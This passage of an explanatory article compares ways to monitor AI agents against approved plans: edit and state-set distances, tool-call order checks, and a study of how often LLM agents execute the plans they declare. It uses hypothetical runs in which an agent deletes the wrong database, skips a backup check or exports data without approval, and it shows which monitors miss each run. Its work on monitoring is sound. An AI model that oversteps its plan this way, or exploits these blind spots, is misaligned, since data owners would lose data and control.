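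In the same paper, Bringmann called finding such an argument for edit distance a wide-open problem. Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk found one in 2015. The same year, Bringmann and Künnemann proved a similar bound for dynamic time warping, as did Amir Abboud, Backurs and Virginia Vassilevska Williams.

### The refutation of October 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the new algorithm works for clauses of any fixed length. Its running time is roughly 2 to the power of N log log N / √(log N), times a polynomial. Because the exponent grows more slowly than N, this contradicts both SETH and the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns clauses of three variables. OpenAI also published a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Anthropic released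 its own refutation soon afterwards, and a month later Cook (2026) reported a simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

The quadratic lower bounds still hold because they need only a weaker assumption, the *Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis*. Suppose there are two lists of n people, and each person has a row of 0s and 1s marking the hours when they are busy. The problem is to decide whether someone on the first list and someone on the second are never busy at the same time. Checking every pair takes about n² comparisons. The hypothesis is that, for any ε > 0, no algorithm can solve the problem in n<sup>2−ε</sup> steps, even when the number of hours is only a large enough constant times log n.

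Satisfiability can be turned into the orthogonal vectors problem much as it can be turned into curves. Each person stands for an assignment to half of the variables and each hour for a clause, and a person is busy in the hours whose clauses their half fails to satisfy. If two people are never busy at the same time, their assignments together satisfy the whole formula. A fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would therefore give a fast algorithm for satisfiability. The reverse doesn't follow, so, as Huang and colleagues point out, refuting SETH would not by itself refute the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis. Bringmann had already observed in 2014 that his proof also works from orthogonal vectors.

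### Whether faster algorithms have followed

No exact algorithm that runs in n<sup>2−ε</sup> time has yet followed for any of the three measures. Chukhin writes in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (November 2026) that the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis remains open and that the new satisfiability algorithms are not known to solve the Orthogonal Vectors problem faster. He also proves, without assuming any hypothesis, that one restricted kind of circuit, with a fixed number of layers, can't do much better than checking all the pairs when the rows are somewhat longer. Ordinary programs don't have this restriction, so the proof supports the hypothesis but doesn't settle it.

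Other researchers still rely on the hypothesis. *Pattern Matching with Edits in Õ(n+k^3·n/m) Time* (2026) uses it to argue that the classic algorithms for finding approximate matches in a text are nearly as fast as possible when many edits are allowed. Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, instead derives the quadratic bounds for edit distance and dynamic time warping from a different hypothesis about satisfiability, so the bounds are still conditional.

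The Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis has lost much of its support, however. One of the main reasons to believe it was SETH, which has been refuted. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, refuted another hypothesis that had supported the hardness of orthogonal vectors for rows of moderate length, using an algorithm that came almost entirely from AI models. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) describes two more well-known hypotheses that were refuted in the same month as SETH. One of them held that no algorithm much faster than n² could decide whether three of n numbers add up to zero. With so many related conjectures refuted, it would be unwise to treat the quadratic bounds as permanent.

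Even so, a refutation might make little practical difference. The new algorithm for three numbers takes time n<sup>1.9992</sup>. For a million numbers, that is about 1% less than n², and the algorithm's more complicated steps could easily cancel the gain.

### Shortcuts for a monitor

Approximation has advanced much further. Gorbachev (2026), in *Edit Distance Approximation*, notes that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a randomised algorithm that comes within a factor of 1 + ε of the edit distance in near-linear time. The algorithm predates the refutation of SETH and doesn't depend on it. It requires every edit to have the same weight, so it can't handle weights like those the database owner chose for her migration. Gorbachev also shows that, if the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis holds, no algorithm much faster than n² can approximate edit distance within any fixed factor for arbitrary weights.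 This limit applies, for example, when adding a step and leaving it out have different weights, as in the owner's scheme.

Huang and colleagues found an algorithm that approximates Fréchet distance to within a constant factor in time n<sup>1+ε</sup>. But their upper limit on that factor grows extremely fast as ε shrinks, so the guarantee is of little use for checking a corridor. A slower method comes within a factor of slightly more than 3. If such a method never underestimates the distance and the corridor is 1 km wide on each side, a result of up to 1 km proves that the vehicle stayed in the corridor, a result well above 3 km proves that it left, and anything in between needs an exact check. Approximation may be harder for dynamic time warping. Wang shows that, under another unproved hypothesis, no deterministic algorithm much faster than n² can come within a constant factor.

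A monitor can often avoid approximation because it only has to check whether the distance is above its threshold. When every edit has weight 1, the Landau–Vishkin algorithm computes an edit distance of k between records of n steps in time proportional to n + k². For two records of a million steps and a threshold of 100 edits, it can find the distance or show that it is above 100 in roughly a million operations instead of a trillion. For dynamic time warping, when steps count only as equal or different, a similar algorithm takes time proportional to nk, or about 100 million operations in this example.

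Fréchet distance is also easier to approximate for realistic routes. If neither path packs much of its length into a small area, algorithms can approximate the distance to any chosen accuracy in near-linear time. A straight route meets this condition, but an aircraft that circles above an airport for an hour violates it by flying hundreds of kilometres within a small part of the map.

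## State-set distance in automated planning

Run 5 deletes the wrong database, but every distance that uses only tool names scores it 0. A monitor can detect the error by recording what each step changed instead of which tool the agent called. Researchers in automated planning developed ways to compare plans by these changes long before language-model agents existed.

An *automated planner* is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Each action has *preconditions*, the facts that must be true before it can happen, and *effects*, the facts it makes true or false. Planners often return several plans, and a measure of distance between plans helps them avoid near-duplicates. For example, an application that relies on outside web services may need a second plan that is unlikely to fail at the same time as the first. Srivastava, Nguyen and colleagues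 (2007), in *Domain Independent Approaches for Finding Diverse Plans*, proposed comparing plans by their actions, their causal links or the states they pass through.

### Actions, causal links and states

All three comparisons can use the *Jaccard distance*, which is the share of elements that belong to only one of two sets:

J(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

where |A ∩ B| is the number of elements in both sets and |A ∪ B| is the number in at least one. It is 0 if the sets are the same and 1 if they have nothing in common.

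- *Action-set distance* compares the sets of actions in the two plans.
- *Causal-link distance* compares their sets of causal links. A causal link consists of an action, a fact that it makes true and a later action that needs this fact.
- *State-set distance* compares the sets of states that the plans pass through.

For the database migration, suppose the monitor records one fact for each planned step: a backup exists, the backup has been checked, the data is on the new server, the new copy has been verified, the old copy has been removed, and the report has been issued. The plan then passes through seven states, from the first, where none of these facts is true, to the last, where all six are.

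Suppose also that the owner describes the plan with five causal links. C needs the backup from B, and V needs the migrated data from M. D needs both the checked backup from C and the verified copy from V, and R needs the deletion from D. These are the distances between the approved plan and the six runs:

| Run | Action set | Causal links | State set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: verifies twice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
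| 2: skips the backup check | 1/6 | 2/5 | 9/11 |
| 3: deletes before verifying | 0 | 1/5 | 1/4 |
| 4: exports data | 1/7 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 5: deletes the wrong database | 0 | 1/5 | 3/8 |
| 6: deletes two days late | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Action-set distance ignores order and repetition, so it detects only the missing check and the export. It is also 0 for D B C M V R, which deletes the database before backing it up.

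Comparing state sets reveals the wrong deletion in run 5. The old copy still exists after D, so the run never reaches the plan's last two states. It ends in a state that the plan doesn't contain, with the report out and the old copy still there. The two sets share five of their eight distinct states, so the distance is 3/8.

State-set distance also detects the early deletion in run 3, because the run enters a state in which the old copy is gone and the new one is unverified. Moving the deletion even earlier increases the distance. The run D B C M V R, which starts with the deletion, scores 8/11 even if the log marks every later step as done. Levenshtein distance, by contrast, is 2 for both runs.

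The skipped backup check scores high mostly because of its position in the plan, not its importance. The fact that a skipped step would have added is missing from every later state, so skipping an early step changes most of the run. Skipping the report at the end would add only 1/7 to the score.

Causal-link distance works best in this example. With a threshold of 0.1, it accepts run 1 and rejects runs 2 to 5, which edit distance could do only with the owner's hand-picked weights. This result depends on the owner's decision to make the safety checks preconditions of D. The delete command will run without those checks, so a model with only the software's requirements would have no link from V to D, and run 3 would score 0. The score for run 4 assumes that X reads the migrated data, which adds a link from M to X.

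According to *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2011), comparing actions requires no extra information, comparing causal links requires a theory of the domain, and comparing states requires a simulator to work out what each action does. A monitor can observe the states directly after a run, but to stop a deletion before it happens, it needs the simulator to predict the resulting state.

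### Sets and sequences of states

Suppose an engineer needs remote access to a server for a repair. In the approved plan, access is closed, then open, then closed again. In the run, the engineer follows these steps but then reopens access and leaves it open. The plan and the run contain the same two states, open and closed, so the state-set distance between them is 0.

State sets reveal some changes in the order of the migration's steps because each step adds a fact that remains true, so a state shows which steps the agent has already taken. If a later step can undo a fact, the same state can recur, and the set doesn't show when or how often.

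A *state-sequence distance* keeps the order by comparing the states after each step. Nguyen and colleagues define it as

δ<sub>S</sub> = (1/n) [ J(s₁, t₁) + … + J(s<sub>m</sub>, t<sub>m</sub>) + n − m ],

where s<sub>i</sub> and t<sub>i</sub> are the states after step i, n is the number of steps in the longer plan and m the number in the shorter. Each leftover state counts as a complete mismatch. In the access example, the first two steps match and the third has no partner, so the distance is 1/3. A check of the final state would also detect the open access. If the engineer closed it once more, that check would pass, but the sequence would still show a second opening.

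Comparing states position by position can give a harmless repeat a higher score than a wrong or early deletion. Run 1 scores 0.20 because the second verification shifts every later state one position later. The early deletion in run 3 scores only 0.07, and the wrong deletion in run 5 scores 0.06.

Nguyen and colleagues also give a version in which the shorter plan stays in its final state until the longer one ends. This lowers run 1's score to 0.05, which is still too close to the harmful runs' scores to set a threshold comfortably between them. The monitor could instead apply dynamic time warping to the states, so that a second verification would add nothing to the distance but reopening the access would increase it.

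### Facts that nobody listed

A state-set distance depends on which facts are recorded. Checking a backup changes nothing in the database, so a list that covers only the database would probably leave out "backup checked". Without this fact, run 2 passes through the same states as the plan, and its distance falls from 9/11 to 0.

The export in run 4 also leaves the database unchanged. If the monitor records whether a copy exists outside the company, the run's last three states contain a fact that never occurs in the plan, and the run's distance rises from 0 to 1/2. The monitor needs evidence for this fact from outside the database, such as the network log. It can detect the delay in run 6 by recording whether the old copy is overdue for deletion. This adds one state and gives a distance of 1/8, if the monitor checks the state even when the agent does nothing.

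Facts that change with every step, such as the number of lines in the log, cause false alarms just as millisecond timestamps do. If the list included that number, run 1 would score 1/2, the same as the export, because no state after the second verification would match the plan.

State-sequence distance has the opposite weakness. It compares each pair of states by the share of facts that differ, so adding facts that never change lowers the distance. With 94 extra facts that are true throughout, run 3's state-sequence distance falls from 0.07 to 0.003. Its state-set distance stays at 1/4 because that measure counts two states as different unless they match completely.

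### Unplanned states in a live run

During a run, a monitor can count the states the agent has entered that are not in the plan. This count never falls. It becomes 1 in run 3 when the agent deletes the old copy, and in run 2 at M, when the data is on the new server but the backup is still unchecked.

If the owner allows C and M in either order, she can add that state to the permitted ones. Run 2 then first reaches an unplanned state at V, where the alignment cost also rises.

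An agent that does nothing enters no unplanned states, so this check has the same gap as a Hausdorff distance measured only from the track to the route. At the end of the run, the monitor should also check that the agent has reached the plan's final state.

### When the measures disagree

Srivastava and colleagues illustrate how much the choice matters with three plans for a problem with three goals. Plan 1 takes three actions at once, each of which achieves a goal. Plan 2 takes the same actions one after another. Plan 3 achieves the goals in the same order as plan 2, but uses different actions for the second and third. The Jaccard distances are:

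| Pair | Action set | Causal links | State set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Plans 2 and 3 | 4/5 | 5/6 | 0 |

Plan 2 is the same as plan 1 and very different from plan 3 when they are compared by actions or causal links, but it is the same as plan 3 and different from plan 1 when they are compared by states. Which plan is closest to plan 2 therefore depends on whether the user cares about the methods or the intermediate results.

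In another example from Nguyen and colleagues, plans p1 and p2 share two of their three actions, so their action-set distance is 0.5. The third action differs and changes two causal links in each plan, so their causal-link distance is higher, at 4/7. Plans p1 and p3 share no actions, so their action-set distance is 1, but their state-sequence distance is 13/18, or 0.5 if we assume the shorter plan stays in its final state.

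In practice, the measures often agree. When Srivastava and colleagues had a planner find plans with different actions for a set of delivery problems, the plans usually had different states and causal links too. The reverse was less common. But the planner was deliberately looking for plans that differed from each other. Small departures, such as those in runs 3 and 5, can change the states without changing the set of actions.

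### What people expect from a robot

In *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016), Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues tested how these distances relate to human judgement. They call a robot's plan *explicable* if its actions match what an observer expects. For example, a passenger may find a self-driving car's sharp lane change reckless even if the car can make it safely.

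The main experiment used a simulated car and 40 plans for 16 driving problems. Twenty people with driving licences watched the simulations and marked each action as explicable or not. A plan's score was the share of its actions that a person found explicable. Each plan had four raters, and the study collected 159 ratings.

The participants also answered eight questions about how such a car should behave. All 20 wanted it to signal before changing lanes, and 15 wanted it to take its turn at a four-way stop instead of waiting until the junction was clear. Kulkarni and colleagues built a model of people's expectations from the majority answers, leaving out two questions that divided the participants. They used it to generate the plans people would expect, and measured the distance from each of the car's plans to the closest expected plan by actions, causal links and state sequence.

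They then trained several statistical methods to predict people's scores from the three distances. They did the same for a robot that delivers parcels, electronic devices and drinks, using 40 ratings. The table shows R², the share of the variation in people's scores that each method accounted for.

| Method | Car | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 53.7% | 31.4% |
| AdaBoost | 61.3% | 67.0% |
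| Decision tree | 74.8% | 39.6% |
| Random forest | 90.5% | 75.3% |

Ridge regression uses a weighted sum of the distances, as a simple monitor probably would. It accounted for about half of the variation in the ratings for the car and less than a third for the delivery robot. The random forest can learn more complicated relationships, but its result of 90.5% is probably too optimistic. The figures seem to measure how well each method fitted the plans it had learned from, and a random forest can nearly memorise a set as small as the 40 rated car plans.

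A test on new problems gives better evidence. Kulkarni and colleagues used the random forest to guide a planner towards explicable plans, and ten people compared the results with the lowest-cost plans for 13 driving problems. The explicable plan had the higher average score on all 13 problems and a higher cost on seven. Nine people rated plans for the delivery robot on eight new problems, and the explicable plans also scored higher there. When an order included a drink, the robot made extra trips so that it couldn't spill the drink on a device.

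Comparing action sets can miss differences in the order of actions. Suppose a car changes lanes by moving sideways three times. People expect it to turn on its left signal first, but an inexplicable plan turns the signal on after the last move. Both plans contain the same actions, so their action-set distance is 0. If the monitor records the car's position and its signal, each plan passes through five states, and only the first and last are the same, so the state-set distance is 3/4. If the monitor recorded only the position, the state-set distance would be 0.

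The share of explicable actions can rise or fall as a plan continues. If a car turns left, parks and then puts on its left signal, the last action lowers the score from 1 to two thirds. As with other scores divided by length, a single bad step has little effect in a long run, so a live monitor would need to record the lowest score so far or each inexplicable action separately.

High scores also depend on people having sensible expectations. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest future research on robots that deceive people by conforming to their mistaken expectations.

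### Detours, padding and swapped trucks

Later researchers criticised these distances for exaggerating trivial differences. Bryce's *Landmark-Based Plan Distance Measures for Diverse Planning* (2014) describes a traveller who drives from place 0 to place 2 via place 1a. A second plan adds a drive from 1a to a side road and back. The detour achieves nothing, but the action-set distance between the plans is 1/2. (Bryce's table gives 2/6, although the two plans contain only four different actions in total.) If the traveller instead takes the original route in a different truck, every action has a new name and the distance from the first plan is 1.

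Bryce's alternative uses *landmarks*, facts that every successful plan must make true at some point. Some landmarks offer a choice, such as passing through 1a, 1b, 1c or 1d. The landmark distance is the average Jaccard distance between the choices that two plans make. The detour and the change of truck both score 0, while a route through 1b scores 1. The measure doesn't count any choice that the program hasn't identified as a landmark, so two plans in another of Bryce's examples have a landmark distance of 0 even though they reach 1a through different places.

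Roberts, Howe and Ray (2014) found in *Evaluating Diversity In Classical Planning* that planners often produced the same plan with extra or rearranged steps. One planner searched for varied plans, measuring the difference between two plans by counting the actions that appeared in only one of them. It returned 1,848 plans for a set of warehouse problems, but only 54 were left after the researchers removed padded and rearranged copies. They proposed a *uniqueness* measure that treats two plans as different only if each contains an action that the other lacks. They also proposed *parsimony*, which is the length of the shortest working plan that can be made using only the original plan's actions, divided by the length of the original plan.

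These corrections suit a planner that offers people a choice, since a pointless extra step doesn't give them a new option, but they are much less suitable for a monitor. The export in run 4 is an unnecessary step, yet it is the one the owner most needs to know about. It contributes to no landmark, so its landmark distance is 0. With tool names alone, the uniqueness measure treats all six runs as copies of the approved plan.

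Even the safety checks would count as padding under parsimony. If the goal is only to have the data on the new server, the old copy gone and the report issued, M D R is enough. The approved plan has twice as many steps, so its parsimony is only 0.5.

Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2023) make a similar criticism in *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* and propose comparing when each plan achieves its subgoals. They tested this on a problem with crates, hoists and trucks. In one comparison, the plans differed only in which trucks they used. In the other, a hoist put down one crate at step 10 in the first plan but at the very end in the second. The distances in the table are 1 minus the similarities reported in the paper.

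| Difference between the plans | Action set | States | Subgoal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different truck | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0 |
| One crate put down later | 0 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

Comparing action sets gives a large distance when one truck is swapped for another, but does not reflect the delay with the crate. Comparing subgoal order gives a small distance for the truck swap and does reflect the delay, which Abdelwahed and colleagues consider closer to human intuition. But the warehouse owner may have approved only one of the trucks. Run 5 also swaps one object for another, and that swap destroys a database.

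### Compression as a distance

Goldman and Kuter (2015), in *Measuring Plan Diversity*, object that the earlier distances have no theoretical basis and can give inconsistent results for the same plans. They define the difference between two plans as how surprising one is to someone who already knows the other. No program can compute this exactly, so they approximate it with *normalised compression distance*:

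NCD(x, y) = [ Z(xy) − min(Z(x), Z(y)) ] / max(Z(x), Z(y)),

where Z is the length of a text after a program such as gzip has compressed it, and xy is the two texts joined together. If y is much like x, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one of them, and the distance is close to 0.

This measure needs no list of facts or preconditions, but it works poorly for short plans. According to *Normalized Information Distance* (2008), it meets the conditions for a metric only up to an error proportional to (log n)/n, where n is the length in bits of the longest text. The error is small for long logs but can be large for a six-letter plan. The gzip format also adds at least 18 bytes to every file, three times the length of that plan.

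Compressed length is also a poor guide to how much damage a run does. In a long log, replacing one database's name with another barely changes the compressed length, so deleting the wrong database in run 5 would add almost nothing to the distance.

### Named features instead of a distance

More recent work replaces the single number with features that the user chooses. Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2024), in *Behaviour Planning*, argue that a distance can't explain why two plans differ. Their planner sorts plans into a grid with one dimension for each feature, and each cell is a *behaviour*. For rovers that collect samples, the features might be the order of the samples and the number of rovers.

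They compared two sets of three plans each. The first set scored higher for diversity, whether distance was measured by actions (0.81 against 0.55) or by states (0.47 against 0.29). But its plans covered only two behaviours, while those in the second set covered three. A user who wanted a choice of sampling orders and rover numbers would therefore have done better with the second set, despite its lower scores.

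Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Cities to Games*, applied the method to three new areas. They sorted versions of the Aladdin story by who marries whom, land-use plans for the town of St Andrews by their sustainability and diversity, and ways to finish a Super Mario level by whether Mario kills or avoids an enemy. Two Aladdin stories that end with the same marriages count as the same behaviour, even if the couples fall in love in different ways.

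The owner of the database could use such a grid to monitor her migration. Her features might be whether the agent checked the backup before the deletion, whether it verified the new copy by then, which database it deleted, when it did so, and how many copies exist outside the company. The approved plan occupies one cell, and runs 2 to 6 each fall into a different one. An alarm could identify which feature had changed, and run 1 would raise no alarm. But if the agent also gave a stranger access to the new database, the run would stay in the approved cell, because none of her features covers access.

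## Order checks on plans that agents declare

Developers who test agents mostly use something simpler than a distance. They write down the tool calls they expect, and a program checks whether the agent's calls match. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* defines three checks that a run passes or fails, and two scores:

- *Exact match*: the agent makes the expected calls in the expected order, and no others.
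- *In-order match*: all the expected calls occur in the right order, but there may be other calls in between.
- *Any-order match*: all the expected calls occur, in any order, and there may be other calls too.
- *Precision*: the share of the agent's calls that appear among the expected ones.
- *Recall*: the share of the expected calls that the agent made.

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, calls the any-order match *superset* mode. It also has a *subset* mode, which passes any run that contains only expected calls, even if some are missing. By default, two calls count as equal only if their arguments match, though a developer can change this. Arguments matter in Google Cloud's sample data, where the agent should switch off device 2 but switches off device 3. This is the same kind of mistake as deleting the wrong database in run 5.

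Here are the results for the six migrations when the program compares arguments as well as tool names:

| Run | Exact | In order | Any order | Subset | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: verifies twice | fail | pass | pass | pass | 1 | 1 |
| 2: skips the backup check | fail | fail | fail | pass | 1 | 0.83 |
| 3: deletes before verifying | fail | fail | pass | pass | 1 | 1 |
| 4: exports data | fail | pass | pass | fail | 0.86 | 1 |
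| 5: deletes the wrong database | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 6: deletes two days late | pass | pass | pass | pass | 1 | 1 |

With tool names alone, run 5 would pass everything too.

The unapproved export in run 4 passes both the in-order and the any-order match. An in-order match works like an edit distance that ignores extra steps, so it accepts any number of them, of any kind. This is reasonable for a research agent that runs a few more searches than expected, but the database's owner cares a great deal about what the agent does beyond the plan.

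The owner could require a run to pass both the in-order match and the subset check. Of the six runs, only the harmless repeat and the late deletion would then pass. But the two checks together still allow a planned step to occur an extra time in the wrong place. In B C M D V D R, the agent deletes the old copy before verifying the new one, then calls the delete tool again. The run contains all the expected calls in the right order and no unexpected ones, so it passes both checks. To catch it, she needs a separate rule that D may never come before V.

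Precision and recall ignore order, so run 3 gets a perfect score on both. Pydantic, another maker of testing tools, has a version that takes order into account. It finds the longest sequence of calls that occurs in the same order in both records, then divides its length by the length of each record to get precision and recall. Run 3 scores 5/6 on both. However, runs 1 and 4 get the same scores as each other, because each has one extra call.

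Averaging can also hide a failure. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) gives the agent a 1 or a 0 for each request in a test case and averages the results. According to ADK's *Evaluation Criteria*, the developer sets the passing threshold for that average. With a threshold of 0.8, an agent could make the wrong calls on two requests out of ten and still pass, even if one of those calls deleted a database.

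### Plans that models write for themselves

All of these checks need someone to write down the expected calls. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* instead uses the plan the model writes before it starts. Nobody has approved this plan, but a monitor can still compare the run with it.

The study tested three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) on four benchmarks. ALFWorld has 134 household tasks in a text simulation, such as cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. Mind2Web has 1,341 tasks on websites, and WebArena has another 204. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bugs in real software. Each model chose among four planning modes:

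- *Predefined*: the agent follows a fixed list of steps.
- *Sequential*: the agent takes one step at a time and may revise the rest of the plan after each.
- *Hierarchical*: the agent divides the task into subgoals, and the subgoals into smaller steps.
- *Search*: the agent writes several competing plans and tries each from a fresh start, and a language model picks the best attempt.

The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the agent had no plan and used ReAct, a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result. In the second, the model chose a mode and wrote a plan, and the agent ran the same loop with the plan in its instructions, but nothing forced it to follow the plan. In the third, a router sent the task to a program built for the chosen mode, which supplied the steps.

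For the second condition, a rule-based verifier checks whether the agent kept to its plan. The verifier first removes any text that doesn't describe an action. It then matches each remaining step to the agent's actions, using rules written for each benchmark, and passes the run if every step has a match in the declared order. As with Google Cloud's in-order match, extra actions in between don't count against the agent. In one example, the plan is to take a mug from the countertop, and the agent has to visit two countertops before it finds one. The verifier doesn't check whether an action worked, so a backup check that returned an error could count as done.

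### How often agents kept to their plans

The table shows the percentage of runs that passed the order check when the plan was only part of the agent's instructions. Each range runs from the lowest of the three models to the highest.

| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 21.5–27.4 | 36.5–49.6 | 4.8–21.4 | 0–1.2 | 0 |
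| Mind2Web | 28.2–44.6 | 24.8–39.2 | 13.4–31.2 | 8.6–12.7 | 4.2–11.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.1–25.4 | 13.3–25.6 | 4.1–15.5 | 5.6–21.2 | 0–3.6 |
| WebArena | 42.2–67.9 | 59.1–68.7 | 39.7–64.1 | 18.4–52.3 | 5.4–32.5 |

The study's abstract gives a range of 22 to 45%. This leaves out WebArena, where agents did better, and Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench Verified. The text attributes WebArena's higher figures to short plans, averaging 3.3 to 3.8 steps. But the study's results table gives WebArena averages of 5.1 to 6.7 steps, longer than on SWE-bench Verified, so short plans can't explain the higher figures.

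Longer plans would fail more often even if the error rate per step were constant, because a single missing step fails the whole run. If an agent had an independent 80% chance of completing each step in order, it would keep to 33% of five-step plans but only 11% of ten-step plans. On Mind2Web, the decline is close to what a constant error rate would produce. On ALFWorld it is much steeper. Based on their results for plans of four or five steps, agents with a constant error rate would have kept to about 13 to 25% of plans with eight to ten steps, but they kept to almost none. Harder tasks may have longer plans, and every agent had a limit of 24 actions, so some runs may have ended before the agent reached the last steps.

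Agents followed hierarchical plans least often on ALFWorld, where 0.8 to 11.4% of these plans passed, compared with 30.5 to 49.4% of sequential plans. Hierarchical plans were also about twice as long, so it's hard to tell whether the structure or the length caused the difference.

### Passing the check and solving the task

With DeepSeek-V4 on ALFWorld, 27.4% of runs passed the order check but 48.0% completed the task, so at least a fifth of the runs completed the task without passing the check. On Mind2Web, the same model followed its plan in 44.6% of the runs that the verifier could score but completed only 3.8% of tasks. More than a third of its runs therefore followed the plan and failed.

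Some of the successful departures were probably sensible. On ALFWorld, the agent doesn't know where anything is when it writes its plan. If it plans to take a pepper shaker from the countertop and finds it in a cupboard, it should change the plan. Sequential mode allows this by definition, but the verifier compares the run with the plan as first written, so an agent that chose sequential mode could fail the check for a revision the mode permits.

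In other cases the matching may be wrong. A plan might mention a "sink" when the simulation calls it a "sinkbasin", and the verifier's rules have to connect the two. To test the verifier, two people independently judged whether the agent had kept to its plan in each of 100 ALFWorld runs. They agreed on 71. *Cohen's kappa* is 0 when two judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.35 between the two people, and 0.31 and 0.34 between the verifier and each of them.

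The study presents this as support for the verifier, because the verifier disagreed with people about as much as they disagreed with each other. But the kappa was 0.35, and chance alone would have produced agreement on about 55 of the 100 runs. It is evidently hard to decide whether a run kept to its plan, even for people who can read the whole record. The verifier's verdict on any single run is therefore weak evidence, and a kappa doesn't show whether the overall percentages are too high or too low. The test also covered only ALFWorld, and each benchmark has its own matching rules.

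An owner can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing her plan in the agent's vocabulary. For example, "Call the backup tool on database 7" leaves less to interpret than "secure the data first".

### The gains from enforced plans

Agents completed more tasks when a program handed out the steps. According to the abstract, the completion rate rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. Both results are for DeepSeek-V4 and compare giving the plan as an instruction with the mode that worked best when the researchers applied it to every task, which wasn't always the mode the model had chosen. The table adds the results for the model's own choice.

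| DeepSeek-V4: tasks completed | No plan | Plan as an instruction | Chosen mode, enforced | Best single mode, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% (Search) |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 5.7% (Search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% (Hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 58.0% (Search) |

When the model chose the mode itself, enforcement still raised success by 24 percentage points on ALFWorld and by 5.5 on SWE-benchVerified, but it made almost no difference on WebArena. Just giving the agent a plan did little on any of the four benchmarks, although Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plan to Action* that a standard plan helped programming agents fix more bugs.

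The ALFWorld result doesn't show that agents succeed more often when they follow their plans. The best mode there was Search, and the order check doesn't apply to it because it has several competing plans rather than one sequence. Predefined mode commits to a fixed order, and with DeepSeek-V4 it completed 55.6% of the tasks, the lowest of the four enforced modes.

Search also gives the agent more than one attempt, but this explains only part of its advantage. When DeepSeek-V4 made three attempts without a plan and the same kind of judge picked the best, it completed 52.6% of the ALFWorld tasks. Counting a task as solved if any of the three attempts succeeded raised the figure to only 60.0%. The candidate plans in Search have to differ, for example in where the agent first looks for an object, which probably helps in a house the agent doesn't know.

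Search starts every attempt from a fresh copy of the simulation, so the database's owner couldn't use it in the same way on a real migration. If the first attempt deletes the wrong database, the second can't start from the same state.

### Faithful by construction

The verifier didn't check the enforced runs. The study counts them as faithful by construction because the log shows that the program gave the agent the steps in the declared order. But the agent may not complete every step it is given. In several modes, the instructions describe each step as "a HINT, not a rigid script" and tell the agent to ignore it if the task needs something else.

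Suppose the migration used such a program. It gives the agent step C, the agent decides the backup looks fine and does nothing, and the program moves on to M. The program's log reads B C M V D R, which matches the plan, but the backup tool has no record of a check. The agent has skipped the same step as in run 2, yet the run gets a perfect score. To detect the missing check, the monitor has to compare the plan with the tool calls themselves.

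This difference can be large. The study separately counted how many planned steps agents completed in enforced runs. In hierarchical mode on SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4 planned an average of 13.7 steps per task, completed 2.0 of them, and finished the whole plan in only 0.5% of runs. This was still its best mode on that benchmark, with 44.2% of the bugs fixed. On ALFWorld, the three models completed 79 to 85% of their hierarchical steps but finished the whole plan in only 30 to 41% of runs.

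Enforcement therefore seems to help for reasons other than strict adherence. Dividing a task into small pieces may keep the model working on one thing at a time, and the hierarchical and Search programs also call the model more often. A more direct test of whether adherence helps would compare the success rates of runs that kept to their plans and runs that didn't, on tasks of similar difficulty.

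### Language-model judges of adherence

A language model can also judge, without matching rules, whether an agent followed its plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* uses such a judge in addition to its verifier. The judge reads the plan and the record of the run, and scores the run from 0 (the agent didn't follow the plan) to 3 (it completed nearly all of it).

The judge and the verifier can score the same run differently. If the agent explicitly revises its plan, the judge compares later actions with the new version, while the verifier keeps using the original. Only the judge gives partial credit for an incomplete plan. Neither penalizes extra actions unless they replace a planned step or prevent its completion, so the export in run 4 would probably get a 3. The study compared its verifier with human judgments but reports no such comparison for this judge.

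*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on judges. GPA stands for goal, plan and action, and the framework has a separate judge for each of several qualities, including plan quality, tool choice and adherence to the plan. Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, and the main test used 117 recorded runs of a research agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web.

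These are the adherence judge's results on the 59 runs that Jia and colleagues had set aside for testing:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Same score as a person, with the two middle scores merged | 86.4% |
| Within one point of a person's score | 98.3% |
| Correlation with people's scores | 0.92 |
| Cohen's kappa with people's scores | 0.77 |
| Agreement with itself over five repeats (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) | 0.83 |

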